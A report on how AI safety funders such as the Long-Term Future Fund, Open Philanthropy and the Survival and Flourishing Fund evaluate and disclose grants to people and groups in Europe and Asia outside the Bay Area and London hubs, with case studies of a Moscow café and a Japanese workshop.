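# How AI safety philanthropies have evaluated grantees in Europe and Asia

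## The funders and what they publish about their grants

AI safety is research, policy work and training that aims to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing catastrophic harm. Some people in the field work for the companies that build AI, while others work in nonprofits, university groups and short training programmes, or alone on a stipend. A few philanthropic funders pay for most of this independent work. Many of these funders developed alongside effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and argument to work out where money does the most good. Most of their decision-makers live in or near the San Francisco Bay Area and London, so an applicant in Prague or Singapore usually asks for money from people who have never met them and may not know anyone who has.

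From here on, a "hub" means either the Bay Area or London together with Oxford and Cambridge. A "non-hub grantee" is a person, organisation or programme in Europe or Asia outside the hubs. An online programme's location is where its organisers live and hold in-person events.

Hubs should be the places where funders can easily meet grantees and ask about them, so London counts as one even in a study of Europe. Longview Philanthropy, one of the larger funders, is based there, according to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Longview Philanthropy*. Oxford is similar. In 2021 the Long-Term Future Fund helped the Centre for the Governance of AI, until then part of the University of Oxford, become an independent nonprofit. The fund's chair already knew the centre's reports and the careers of people it had trained.

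The total for Europe and Asia depends heavily on whether London and Oxford are counted with the rest of Europe. In 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended about $2.35 million for four grantees in London and Oxford: the Centre for the Governance of AI, the Oxford China Policy Lab, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. It recommended about $1.75 million for four others: a research group in Prague, the Simon Institute in Geneva, SaferAI in France and the Singapore AI Safety Hub. Including the London and Oxford grantees raises the Europe and Asia total in this example from about $1.75 million to about $4.1 million.

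### Who pays and who decides

Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in late 2025, is by far the largest funder. It grew out of a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, and the couple still supply most of its money. Salaried staff make the decisions. About 70 people there work on AI safety, and they find most grantees through their own research rather than through applications. Its public database lists 226 AI safety grants for 2025, totaling roughly $400 million. One outside guess for the 2026 total is $1 billion.

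The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) made far smaller grants. It began in 2017 and belonged to EA Funds, a set of programmes that pool donations and are now part of the Centre for Effective Altruism. It made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million, an average of a little over $40,000 each. The fund managers, who judged applications, mostly had other jobs. Asya Bergal, who chaired the fund until 2023, estimated in *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* that they spent 3 to 10 hours a week on the fund. No payout report gives a 2025 total, because the fund had gone a long time without issuing one. The managers closed the fund in August 2026. They split the remaining money between existing applications and longtermist projects (about $2.8 million) and a seed grant for a successor (about $0.9 million), according to *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*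 (2026). EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund* page says the successor has a full-time team and typically makes grants of $10,000 to $150,000.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) organises grant rounds for Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who co-founded Skype and is one of the field's main funders. SFF uses the S-process, which converts several evaluators' stated values for each applicant into grant amounts that the funder can then adjust. The first round on SFF's list of announcements, in late 2019, distributed $2.01 million. In the 2025 round, SFF recommended $34.33 million in grants, and an outside tally, *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*, assigned about $29 million of that to AI. SFF expects to distribute $63.64 million in its main 2026 round alone, although it had earlier estimated $20 million to $40 million for all of that year's rounds.

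Longview Philanthropy mainly advises wealthy donors, and directed over $60 million in 2025. It also ran a small public fund, the Emerging Challenges Fund, which raised $1.5 million from 2,171 donors in 2025. Longview is now closing that fund. Manifund gives individuals, called regrantors, a budget to award as they choose. Its page *Where regrantors give* shows 331 grants totalling $5.1 million since the programme began, with about $2 million of that from the 2025 budget. Macroscopic Ventures, a Swiss nonprofit, gave about $30 million in 2025 and plans to give $100 million in 2026.

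The European AI & Society Fund pools money from 17 partners for groups that want AI to serve the public interest, including social and environmental justice organisations. Most of its grantees would probably not describe their work as AI safety. In its *Annual report 2025*, the fund counted 60 organisations and 14 fellows across 27 countries.

Several of these funders get their money from the same donors. Open Philanthropy supplied about 45% of the LTFF's funding in 2022 (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, *April 2023*, 2023), and Tallinn had given the LTFF $675,000 through the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) in 2021. The chairs of the LTFF and of its sister fund for infrastructure had also joined Open Philanthropy's staff, and in 2023 the two organisations announced that both would step down as chairs to make the organisations more independent of each other. SFF's grant table for 2026 lists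 both Moskovitz and Tallinn as funders. So a non-hub grantee with three funders on its website may have only one or two donors behind it, and approval from both the LTFF and Open Philanthropy in 2022 is weaker evidence than two unconnected approvals would be.

### What they disclose

In its first years, the LTFF published periodic payout reports, which listed grants and explained the fund managers' reasoning. In 2021 it let grantees opt out of these reports. *July 2021* (Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, 2021), which covers grants up to July but has a payout date of 2 October, first announced the change. Bergal and Jonas Vollmer, who then headed EA Funds, gave a fuller announcement on 13 November in *Public reports are now optional for EA Funds grantees*, posting as abergal and Jonas_ (2021). They wrote that opting out would very rarely affect the decision for an individual or a new organisation,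 but might slightly lower an established organisation's chance of a grant.

Bergal's reason was that several people had told the fund they weren't applying because they did not want a public report. She mentioned worries about future jobs and requests for mental health support. Some donors who replied to the announcement were not persuaded. One, posting as DevonFritz, suggested as a compromise that the fund publish the kinds of private grants it made and their cost, without names. Bergal liked the idea but expected some grantees to object even to that. Another donor feared that donations would go into "mysterious black holes". In April 2022 Caleb Parikh, by then running EA Funds, answered that EA Funds referred private grants to private funders, so ordinary donors' money did not go to projects they could not see.

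The next figures don't fit well with that answer. Between January 2022 and April 2023 the LTFF paid out 327 grants worth $12.16 million, and 52 grantees, who received $1.41 million in total, asked not to be included in public reports. Bergal and colleagues counted these among the fund's own grants and mentioned only two referrals to other funders. The 52 grantees received about 12% of the money and, if each received one grant, about 16% of the grants. On that assumption, their grants averaged about $27,000, against $39,000 for the rest, which is consistent with individuals rather than organisations asking for privacy.

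Explanations grew scarcer to save time as well as to protect privacy. EA Funds also launched a searchable database that lists each grant's fund, project summary, grantee and amount. *EA Funds has a public grants database* described the old reports as excellent but slow, and said it was better for fund managers to spend their limited hours evaluating grants. That is reasonable for applicants waiting on an answer, but someone who wants to know why the fund backed a researcher in Warsaw will find only a sentence describing the project.

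Open Philanthropy's public list gives each grant's title, organisation, focus area, amount and date. One entry is a $200,000 grant to Epistea, a Czech organisation, for an AI safety conference. Some grants also have a page with an explanation of a paragraph or more, although the investigators did not always write it. A page from 2020, which survives as a copy in Longterm Wiki's *Effective Altruism Foundation — European Policy Research*, has a note saying that the two investigators had reviewed the text but not written it. Coefficient Giving also makes grants that it does not list. It gave around $1 billion across all causes in 2025, but there is no public figure for how much of the unlisted part went to AI safety.

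The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) publishes more about the amounts of its grants but almost nothing about the reasons for them. Its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists each recipient, the charity that receives the money, and the sums that different groups of evaluators recommended. Asterisks mark grants that at least one evaluator wanted to disown publicly. The stated purpose of a grant is nearly always "General support". Three of the twelve evaluators stayed anonymous. SFF does not share its evaluations beyond its advisers, evaluators and possible funders without the applicant's permission, but evaluators may publish their own inputs if they protect colleagues' anonymity and applicants' privacy.

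Manifund is the most open of the group, since its regranting page includes the reasoning for grants as well as the amounts. Longview keeps much of its work private. Its Frontier AI Fund supported 18 organisations in its first nine months, and Longview offers the report on those grants to people considering donating more than $100,000.

EA Funds has promised that the LTFF's successor, the Transformative AI Fund, will report on its grants better than the LTFF did. When it launched the fund on 11 August 2026, it promised to publish quarterly reports with totals by cause area and grant size, an assessment of impact, and "representative write-ups" of what the fund supported and why. Private grants will stay out of the database but will count in the totals, which is close to what DevonFritz had asked for almost five years earlier. However, the fund will choose which write-ups are representative,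 and it has not promised a breakdown by country.

The first report is due before the end of 2026. In mid-August, a few days after the fund launched, the forum's page on it, *Transformative AI Fund* (2026), contained only the two launch announcements. Giving What We Can, which assesses grantmakers on behalf of donors, plans to evaluate the fund in early 2027, when it expects the fund to have a track record, according to *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund*.

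### Counting non-hub grants, and reading silence

For these reasons, a count of non-hub grants is a minimum. The possible undercount depends on the funder, but for the LTFF it can be limited. From January 2022 to April 2023, the LTFF made 275 grants with public entries and 52 private ones. If 30 of the public grants went to non-hub grantees (an invented figure), the true number would be between 30 and 82, or 9% to 25% of all grants. The range is so wide because nobody has published where the private grantees live. There is no particular reason to assume they resemble the public ones, because people whose employer or government dislikes foreign political money have an extra motive to stay off the list, and such people may be more common outside the hubs.

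No such limit exists for Coefficient Giving, because the number of unlisted grants is unknown. SFF's announcement covers "most" of its final recommendations, and SFF warns that some of them may never become grants.

Even a complete list would need sorting by hand, because none of these public tables reliably records where the work happens. The SFF table lists the receiving charity, which can be in a different country from the project. SFF won't fund an individual without a fiscal sponsor (a registered charity that takes the money on the individual's behalf), and many projects use an American one. AI Safety Camp, a training programme with roots in Europe, received its 2025 recommendation through Ashgro, Inc., while the research group in Prague received its own through Epistea, a Czech association. A count by receiving charity would put AI Safety Camp in the United States and the Prague group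 in Europe. SFF's rules allow it to recommend grants to charities in any country except those "considered adversarial to the US", so the absence of a Chinese organisation from its table may reflect law or policy rather than a judgement of quality.

Adding the funders' totals together overstates how much was granted, because some of the money is counted twice. A dollar that Open Philanthropy gave to the LTFF, and that the LTFF then gave to a student in Zurich, appears in both totals.

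It is even harder to establish from public pages what happened after the first grant. This report distinguishes between renewals, formal reviews and retrospectives. A renewal is a further grant from the same funder to the same grantee for continuing or repeated work. A formal review is a written assessment of what an earlier grant achieved, made against stated criteria before the next decision. A retrospective is a study, by the funder or an outsider, of how past grants turned out. Renewals are usually visible on public pages because the grantee's name appears twice, but a formal review may never be published.

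There is good evidence that some funders keep private records of their evaluations. When Michael Townsend of Giving What We Can assessed Longview's public fund, Longview showed him private documents that included the reasoning behind a selection of grants (Townsend, 2023, *Evaluation report — Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund*). The LTFF also scored its applications, though it did not publish the scores for each grant. Bergal and colleagues calculated that the higher bar they adopted at the end of 2022 would have excluded 28% of that year's earlier grants, which they could only have done with numerical ratings. A grantee may therefore have been evaluated even if the funder's database gives no reasoning for the grant. But a funder's private files can't count as evidence of a careful review until someone outside has seen them, and Townsend saw only a selection from one funder.

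## How Long-Term Future Fund managers judged applications

The fullest public account of how the LTFF scored applications dates from its April 2019 round, when five managers received about 100 applications and recommended 23. One manager, Oliver Habryka, worked on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, and wrote 14 of the round's explanations. A reader asked whether the managers had interviewed people, collected references or used the same criteria throughout. Habryka answered in some detail in *Long-Term Future Fund* (2019), the copy of the round's report that he posted on the Effective Altruism Forum.

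### From the spreadsheet to the payout

The managers listed every application in a spreadsheet, with a column for each of the five managers and two advisers. Each person could score an application from −5 to +5, mostly without consulting the others, and abstained if they had a conflict of interest. The managers then held video calls about every application that at least one person had liked. They agreed who would interview an applicant or contact a reference, and discussed the results on the next call. Many scores changed during this process. By the end, almost every successful application had at least two fairly strong supporters and a combined score above 3.

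Habryka and some of his colleagues disliked this method of adding up scores because it favoured applications that everyone vaguely approved of. Suppose all seven managers give one application +1, while another gets +5 from one manager and 0 from the rest. The first totals 7 and the second only 5, although nobody is excited about the first.

Late in the review, the managers tried a new method in which each of them proposed grants for 15% of the budget and for 45% of it. Grants in the 15% share went ahead mostly at that manager's discretion, unless a colleague vetoed them. The managers then added grants from the 45% shares until the money ran out. The method changed the outcome very little, adding one grant and removing another, but they adopted it anyway. If the budget was close to the $923,150 they recommended, each manager's 15% share was about $138,000, and an applicant in Moscow or Zürich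 could get a grant from it by convincing that manager, as long as no colleague vetoed it.

The Centre for Effective Altruism, which handled the money, had the final say on whether it could make each grant. The manager most enthusiastic about a grant usually wrote the published explanation, so the reasons given are mostly an advocate's. The length of an explanation depended partly on how much time that manager had.

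Strangers had a harder time convincing even one manager. Habryka estimated that an applicant nobody on the team knew took at least 5 extra hours to assess, and often 10, because a manager had to interview them, collect testimonials and analyse their case. Without that work, he expected the average grant to do more harm than good. He estimated that judging the whole round anonymously would have added 250 to 500 hours to the roughly 80 it already required. He listed the lack of time for such assessments among the common reasons for rejecting a plan that seemed good, and thought it probably explained why so many grantees had dealt with the managers before.

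The 2019 round also had a minimum grant of $10,000, and Habryka said some applicants failed because they asked for less. He defended the minimum by estimating that each grant cost the Centre for Effective Altruism about $2,000 in staff time. One commenter proposed counting that cost against each application instead of setting a minimum, since a $5,000 grant might still be worth many times its cost. The minimum probably mattered more in places where $5,000 covers several months of living expenses. The fund later dropped it in practice, and in August 2022 granted $745 to help someone take part in an online AI safety course.

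Managers said less in public about the procedure in later years. By 2023, one of them said that the choice of method was up to whoever was evaluating the grant, and that managers often received batches of similar applications. They were also busier. The fund received about 90 applications a month in early 2023, and by that summer had four permanent managers and five guest managers. If they had split the applications equally and worked the 3 to 10 hours a week that Bergal estimated, each would have had 10 applications a month and 1.3 to 4.3 hours for each one, including meetings and write-ups. Even if they could have rejected half of the applications immediately, they would have had only 2.6 to 8.7 hours for each of the others. Only the managers with the most time could have given many applicants they didn't know the 5 to 10 extra hours that Habryka thought such applicants needed.

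### A café in Moscow

The largest grant in the April 2019 round to a project in continental Europe was $50,000 for Kocherga, an "anti-café" in Moscow where visitors paid for their time rather than for food and drink. Effective altruists met there, as did rationalists, a community interested in reasoning better that overlaps heavily with LessWrong. Vyacheslav Matyuhin applied on behalf of the team, which wanted to hire two more people, improve its workshops and build a website where members could organise their own meetings. The team also needed help with current expenses until the café became profitable.

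In the Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2019* (2019), Habryka first considered what Russian rationalists had already done. They had translated two long works popular in the community and raised money from the public to distribute over 7,000 printed copies of one, the novel *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*. Kocherga's events drew roughly 100 attendees a week. Habryka also relied on an article the team had written about itself on LessWrong, from which he concluded that they were good at running events, that attendance and income had grown steadily, and that they took careful thinking seriously.

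This evidence varies in strength. A campaign that distributes 7,000 books is hard to fake, but Habryka credited it to the Russian community as a whole, so it is only indirect evidence about the people running the café. The attendance figure is about the café itself, but Habryka did not say where it came from. The article was the team's own account, and Habryka mentioned no reference from anyone who had visited.

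Habryka described Kocherga as financially self-sustaining and largely self-sufficient for four years, but it applied for money to cover its running costs, and he did not discuss the mismatch. The café may have covered its costs for years and then fallen short, or it may have survived because its founders paid themselves very little. Its accounts would probably have shown which.

Habryka knew of no major insights or unusually talented people from the Russian community, and expected that the language barrier was a large part of the reason. He also found it hard to judge policy work that only people in Russia, or Russian speakers, could do. He mostly attributed the lack of visible results to his own limited view of the community rather than holding it against the applicants. This seems fair, but his main doubt about the grant was still unresolved when he recommended it.

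Habryka hoped the grant would let Kocherga help talented people and ideas move from Russia to the English-speaking world, where he expected most progress on the problems he felt able to evaluate. He thought the application fitted the EA Meta Fund, a sister fund for community building, slightly better, but that fund had already declined it. Before making more grants like this one, he wanted to talk more with the organisers and learn about the structure and culture of the Russian communities.

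He added another reason a few months later, in the Long-Term Future Fund's *August 2019* (2019). He often funded a project that passed a moderate bar for quality because it was one of the few available of a kind he considered important. His first example was Kocherga, which he saw as the only promising project in Russia building this kind of infrastructure. That reasoning helps applicants in places where few people apply, and it partly makes up for the fund's lack of contacts there. It also means the manager has nothing local to compare the project with.

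In 2021 Nuño Sempere reviewed the fund's early grants in *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* and asked Matyuhin what had happened. Matyuhin said the grant had kept Kocherga going until 2020, after which it became financially independent. It had moved online and was running 8 to 12 events a week, with about 100 to 120 registrations. He said he had felt somewhat burnt out but had become more optimistic about the project's impact.

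Sempere rated the grant "As successful as expected", while noting that it was difficult to evaluate for someone who wasn't Russian. I think even this cautious verdict rests on little evidence, because the figures came from the organiser and registrations for a video call are not equivalent to in-person attendance. Still, the café survived, and it apparently needed the money to do so. Sempere quoted nothing that addresses Habryka's main hope, that people and ideas would move from Russia into the wider field. Two reviewers in a row had run into the language barrier, and neither mentioned asking a Russian speaker outside the project for an opinion.

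### The people Habryka knew

Habryka had much more information about some of the grantees who lived closer to him. He recommended $20,000 for Connor Flexman to do independent research, and disclosed that they lived in the same group house. He added that he had not seen "concrete, externally verifiable evidence" of Flexman's judgement and competence. He relied on his own and other people's impressions of Flexman, and on a strong recommendation from the researcher Flexman would work with. Ozzie Gooen, who received $70,000 for forecasting software, had a public record of work, including an earlier product that Habryka admired. Habryka also cited their frequent in-person meetings, in which he had generally found Gooen's reasoning good.

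The documented evidence was better for Kocherga than for Flexman, though Kocherga also received more than twice as much money. Personal knowledge of Flexman made up for the weaker evidence, but nobody could vouch for Matyuhin's team in the same way.

Habryka could be critical of people he knew. The round's biggest grant, $150,000, went to the Center for Applied Rationality, a Bay Area nonprofit that ran workshops on reasoning. Habryka worked in the same building and was technically its employee, since it provided operational support to LessWrong. He used what he knew to list many worries, including that the founding staff had left, that the remaining staff seemed unexcited about the introductory workshops, and that the organisation was struggling to attract talent. He still recommended the grant, partly because he feared that the organisation would otherwise have to let many of its staff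 go. No write-up for a European project in that round gives nearly as much detail about the people involved. A manager who lacks such detail may miss a team's problems as well as its strengths.

### The evidence for other grants

Kocherga received one of the fuller explanations, whereas Helen Toner, another manager, wrote only two sentences about a $17,900 grant to Alex Lintz and collaborators from a Zürich effective altruism group. The grant was for a two-day workshop for Europeans considering careers in AI governance, meaning work on the policies and institutions that shape AI. Toner agreed with the applicants that the area was hard to enter and found the plan promising. She didn't mention references, earlier events or the expected number of participants, though the managers may well have checked some of these.

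The table below sorts the evidence managers cited for the Moscow and Zürich grants and four others connected to Europe or Asia. An empty cell means the manager cited no evidence of that kind in public.

| Project and amount | Personal acquaintance | References | Past work or results | Applicant's own account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kocherga, Moscow, 2019 ($50,000) | | | Translations, 7,000 books, about 100 attendees a week | Article on LessWrong |
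| Zürich workshop, 2019 ($17,900) | | | | Workshop plan |
| Books for olympiad students in Russia and Ukraine, 2019 ($28,000) | Manager did not know the applicant | No major strong endorsement | Partners' earlier projects | Agreements with the olympiads' organisers |
| Stag Lynn, from Latvia, 2019 ($23,000) | Living with one manager | Comments from a second manager | Olympiad medals, help with summer programmes | Plans for the year |
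| Vanessa Kosoy, Israel, 2023 report ($100,000) | | Several positive references | Contributions to online discussions | |
| Workshop in Japan, 2023 report ($72,827) | | | Organisers' help with other programmes | List of invited guests |

A manager who didn't know the applicants could judge them partly by the groups they were coordinating with, as Habryka did with the olympiad grant. Mikhail Yagudin wanted to give copies of the same Harry Potter novel to participants in two mathematics competitions, one in Saint Petersburg and one in Kyiv. The Long-Term Future Fund's managers recommended $28,000, or about $43 for each of the 650 participants, but a private donor paid before the Centre for Effective Altruism had decided. Habryka called the team "the weakest link in the argument". He was reassured that Yagudin was coordinating with the people behind the Russian printing and with a summer programme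 that also gave such books to talented students, because Habryka had evidence that both groups could run projects like this. The reputation of the Russian printing therefore supported two applications in the same round.

One reader objected that the grant lacked evidence and careful analysis, and that a free link to a talk might do more good. Habryka replied that grantmakers should fund whatever they think will be most effective, even if they can't easily communicate the evidence, and then explain as much as they can and look for counterarguments. The two disagreed about what a funder owes its donors. Habryka's approach lets managers act on good private information, but they have much less of it about a team in Russia, so the approach helps such a team less.

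Stag Lynn, a European applicant, had the same advantage as someone in Berkeley whom a fund manager knew personally, but he gained it by living with one. Alex Zhu, who recommended him in the Long-Term Future Fund's August report, had lived with him for part of that summer, while Lynn did odd jobs for him and met people in the community. Lynn had won a gold medal in Latvia's mathematics olympiad and had tried, with two other people, to start an effective altruism group there. Zhu disclosed the conflict of interest and added comments from Habryka, who also knew Lynn and praised his strategic thinking and his work for summer programmes.

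Sometimes an institution in the Bay Area provided the reference. Zhu recommended $30,000 for Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, a Dutch researcher, after speaking to him in some depth. Zhu also cited an internship offer from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley organisation that studies the theory of safe AI. Researchers there would stay in contact with him and give feedback on his progress. For the camp near Madrid that the fund supported in April, Habryka had talked with past participants but did not know any of the organisers very well.

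The Long-Term Future Fund explained its grants in less detail after 2019. In the fund's *April 2020* report (2020), Habryka wrote that his write-ups were somewhat less detailed than before and that he was reducing his time on the fund. The report for January 2022 to April 2023 gave longer explanations for only 15 of the 275 grants with public entries, about 5%. Two of those 15 are the clearest cases from Asia.

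Kosoy, an Israeli researcher, received $100,000 to cover half of her stipend for two years, while the Machine Intelligence Research Institute paid the other half. She uses mathematics to try to explain how learning machines might behave and how to make them safe. Habryka admitted that he had engaged relatively little with her central work and had found nobody who could explain it to him straightforwardly. He relied instead on several positive references and on her online comments, which suggested to him that she understood the problem deeply. Although she lived far from the field's hubs, the fund already knew her, having made her a similar grant in 2020.

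The other case is a two-day workshop in Japan. The applicant was Conjecture, a London company, so this was a hub grantee working in Asia. Conjecture and Araya, a Japanese AI company, planned to bring together about 40 people, half of them AI researchers and half AI safety researchers from Britain and the United States. Caleb Parikh, who evaluated the application, knew of very little outreach to strong academic communities in Japan, Singapore or South Korea, and was excited about more. He looked through the guest list and felt good about the British and American names, but found the Japanese guests harder to judge because he did not know Japan's AI scene.

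Habryka had faced much the same problem with Moscow. Each manager saw a large gap that the project might fill, but could assess the English-speaking side much better than the local one. Parikh also trusted Conjecture to run events competently. A Japanese group with the same plan but no such reputation would have had to convince him some other way. Parikh had not reviewed the outcome when he wrote his explanation, but Conjecture later told him that some Japanese attendees were thinking of starting their own safety organisation.

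The same report describes several larger European programmes in one line each, with no reasoning. The fund gave $134,532 for students at a Swiss summer residency, $110,000 for a summer school in Prague and $68,750 for a fellowship on EU technology policy, a total of more than $313,000. It had explained its $50,000 grant to a Moscow café in 2019 in far more detail, though the Swiss grant in 2022 was nearly three times as large.

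### The break-even comparison

In the discussion under the 2023 report, one manager guessed that they did explicit cost-benefit calculations for 5% to 20% of grants. Another had done calculations for whole classes of projects, such as independent researchers or websites, and then applied rough rules to individual applications. A third more often compared applications with a "breakeven" grant, one only just worth making.

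Suppose an application costs X times as much as the break-even grant. The manager imagines spending the same total on either C projects like the application or X × C break-even grants, choosing C so that both numbers are whole. The manager should fund the application if the projects like it seem better in expectation, which means the application must produce at least X times the expected benefit of one break-even grant.

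In an invented example, the break-even grant is a $30,000 stipend for independent study, with a 10% chance of producing a researcher who stays in the field. Someone applies for $75,000 to run a workshop in a city where the managers know nobody. The manager compares the workshop with the stipend. The workshop costs 2.5 times as much, so it has to produce at least 0.25 such researchers on average.

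A manager's decision can depend heavily on how well they know the organisers. Suppose a workshop would produce 0.4 researchers on average with competent organisers and none with incompetent ones. A manager who thinks the chance of competence is 50% expects 0.2 researchers and rejects the application. If a few hours of calls raise that chance to 80%, the manager expects 0.32 researchers and approves it. The calls are unnecessary for an organiser the manager already trusts. A fair comparison can therefore still disadvantage organisers the manager doesn't know if nobody makes the calls.

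In explaining the Japanese workshop grant, Parikh said he worried about the integrity and judgement of Conjecture's chief executive, and about giving the company more influence. He also suspected that Conjecture might have paid for the workshop anyway, in which case the grant would fund something less valuable. He therefore treated the grant as about a quarter as cost-effective as it might otherwise have been, though he did not claim that the figure was particularly reliable. In the invented example, a discount that large would mean that the workshop had to look capable of producing one researcher, instead of 0.25, to pass. Parikh put a number on his doubts about the organisers, whom he knew something about, but not on his uncertainty about the Japanese guests.

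The break-even grant also changes with the fund's finances. After raising its bar at the end of 2022, the fund put on hold roughly the bottom 40% of the grants that still passed. Applications that the managers judged good enough could therefore wait for months because donations were low. One applicant commented that they had applied at the end of April and emailed twice over four months without a reply. A manager apologised for the delay and the missed emails.

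### Closure and the case for part-time evaluators

In *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, the fund's lead gave several reasons for closing it in August 2026. Many other funders now made the sorts of grants that had been rare when the fund started, and the managers had other work they considered more valuable. Some of the grants that most excited the lead, which went to individuals, for-profit companies or work close to policy, also caused legal friction. They took up a disproportionate amount of time and created risks for the Centre for Effective Altruism. Over time, the lead had begun to consider only grants the centre could easily handle. A Moscow café that hoped to make a profit is the kind of grantee that might have suffered as a result.

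Many people in AI safety expected very large donations from employees of AI companies and wanted more staff to assess applications. The lead doubted that evaluators' hours were the main constraint on spending billions of dollars well, and thought it mattered more that people notice important ideas others have underrated and act on them. The lead argued that full-time grantmakers are badly placed to do this because they spend little time building organisations or doing technical work. In the lead's view, few know any area deeply without many years of earlier experience, and their past commitments make it hard for them to change their minds quickly. The LTFF had therefore relied largely on people who spent most of their time on the kind of work they funded.

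The lead accepted that dedicated staff are better at getting through large numbers of small grants. I find the case for part-time evaluators convincing for judging research ideas, because an active researcher will usually see more in a proposal than a professional grantmaker would. For Kocherga or the workshop in Japan, however, the managers mainly lacked knowledge of the local people, which working on AI safety in Berkeley does little to provide. They could have gained some of it by spending more hours on interviews and references.

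Fund managers in Berkeley get to know other people there, and readers had objected to this since 2019. One told Habryka that living near a grantmaker, or knowing one in some other way, should not be a key part of getting a grant. Habryka replied that he had never interacted directly with about 6 of the 14 grantees he had written about. He said it mattered more whether someone he trusted would vouch for them, or whether they had shown good judgement in public discussions. For example, one applicant had a referral from the economist Tyler Cowen, with whom Habryka had once exchanged emails. The referral helped, but Habryka gave it less weight because he did not know how readily Cowen gave referrals.

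Another reader suggested spreading the managers across different places. Habryka answered that the fund had chosen managers whose networks did not overlap, and that he was the only one living full-time in the Bay Area. One manager lived mainly in Hong Kong and another in Australia, and Habryka had lived in Europe. He also said he had mostly learned about people by working with them rather than at parties, and he considered this better evidence than an interview, where the applicant is trying to impress.

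These replies are good but incomplete. Six grantees out of 14 is enough to show that personal acquaintance wasn't necessary. But Habryka also wrote that, for the large majority of applications, someone on the team had at least an indirect connection to the applicant, and such connections are surely easier to make in a hub. Although one manager was in Hong Kong, none of the project descriptions in the April 2019 round mentions work in Asia. The fund published no list of rejected applications, so it is possible that nobody in Asia applied.

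Public writing is the most open of the routes Habryka described. In *Could the Fund managers explain how they manage conflicts of interest*, a discussion of the August 2019 grants, one commenter wondered why the grantees differed so much from the people they would have picked. The commenter knew the field mostly through the internet and would have favoured people who wrote interesting posts and comments on LessWrong. Online writing helped Kosoy, and Habryka learned most of what he knew about Kocherga from a LessWrong article. Someone in Warsaw or Seoul can become known this way with few resources, provided they write well in English and choose forums that the managers read.

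Conflicts of interest were harder to justify. Managers were supposed to abstain from scoring when they had a conflict, but Habryka was the main person behind the grant to his housemate, and Zhu recommended Lynn while living with him. Both disclosed the relationship, and Zhu asked a colleague for comments. Disclosure lets donors discount the recommendation, but it doesn't help competing applicants whom the managers don't know.

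The same objection came up when the fund closed. Much of its remaining money was to go through Lightcone Commons, a new platform started by Habryka, and both he and the LTFF's lead would be among the evaluators. To avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest, Lightcone waived its usual 3% platform fee and 2% evaluator fee on the contribution. A commenter on *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* welcomed this but thought the choice of grantees posed a more important conflict, because in such a small field many of them would be friends or former colleagues of the people deciding. The commenter considered this inevitable, and acceptable as long as everyone recognised it.

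## How Open Philanthropy's staff investigated and justified grants

Unlike the LTFF, Open Philanthropy has salaried staff evaluate grants. One or two grant investigators look into each potential grant and write the case for it, and senior colleagues then decide whether they agree. The organisation has kept this arrangement under its new name, Coefficient Giving.

### From first conversation to payment

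Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process* divides grantmaking into five stages. In the first, "strong interest", an investigator finds a person or organisation that might deserve a grant, talks to them, and writes a short note for a manager or another senior colleague. This lets senior staff turn down an idea before the potential grantee has spent much time on it. Some teams use this stage only for large or complex grants. Staff may also skip it when someone has applied through an open call, when a renewal isn't much larger than the last grant, or when a senior staff member draws on a small budget for "discretionary" grants. Open Philanthropy's March 2025 description of the process began with the investigation instead of this stage.

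The investigation usually takes one to three months and about 20 hours of the potential grantee's time. Complex or multi-year grants usually take four to six months. The investigator asks what the grantee wants to do, why it would matter, what could go wrong, and how they would use a larger or smaller grant.

If the investigator still likes the idea, they expand the note into a fuller write-up and send it to their manager and senior leadership. These approvers often decide within a week or two, typically without asking the potential grantee for anything more, so they may know an organisation in Budapest or Singapore only through the investigator's account.

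Legal checks come after senior staff approve a grant. The grants team collects payment details, and Coefficient Giving recommends the grant to an organisation that can pay it, such as the Good Ventures Foundation. That organisation does its own legal checks and gives formal approval. More than 99.5% of the grants that senior staff approved were eventually paid.

Grantees outside the United States wait longer to be paid. In 2024 the median time from formal approval to payment was 22 days for American nonprofits and 40 days for foreign ones. It was 50 days for American universities and 76 days for foreign ones. The foreign figures combine London with Budapest, so the differences reflect American law rather than distance from a hub. An extra 18 days is inconvenient for a small group with little cash, but it is short compared with the investigation.

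After a grant is made, the investigator usually checks in about every six months, by phone or with a form. Coefficient Giving does not normally ask for written reports unless the law or a funding partner requires them. These requirements typically apply to individuals, companies, lobbying projects and foreign organisations without American tax-exempt status. A Hungarian association may therefore have to write a brief report when a Berkeley nonprofit with a similar grant would not.

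Davis (2018), in *An Update to How We're Thinking About Grant Check-Ins*, explained what staff record after check-ins. An "update" is news that raises or lowers their expectations for the grant. A "lesson" changes how they think about giving, and an "impact" is a major milestone that has probably made the world better or worse. For example, Open Philanthropy paid for a programme that aimed to help 150 Haitian farmers get seasonal work in the United States but helped only 58. Staff learned that American farmers were less interested in hiring Haitians than expected, and largely for this reason did not renew the grant. Davis expected most grants to produce no lessons.

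### How much depends on the investigator

Open Philanthropy designed its grant process to rely heavily on trust in the investigator. Helen Toner, who managed the process before she became an LTFF manager, wrote in *Our Grantmaking So Far* that Open Philanthropy wanted someone on staff who knew each field deeply and whose judgement it could mostly follow, so that it could make grants without easily demonstrable evidence. She found it especially attractive to fund very capable people or organisations with a reasonable idea and too little money, and projects that filled an obvious hole in the field. Neither had to have a strong track record.

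A March 2017 addition to the post set numerical limits on this trust. Senior staff had to understand and support at least 50% of each programme officer's grantmaking. For up to another 40%, they only had to be able to easily imagine supporting the grants if they knew more. The officer could spend the remaining 10% without meeting either condition, subject to some basic checks.

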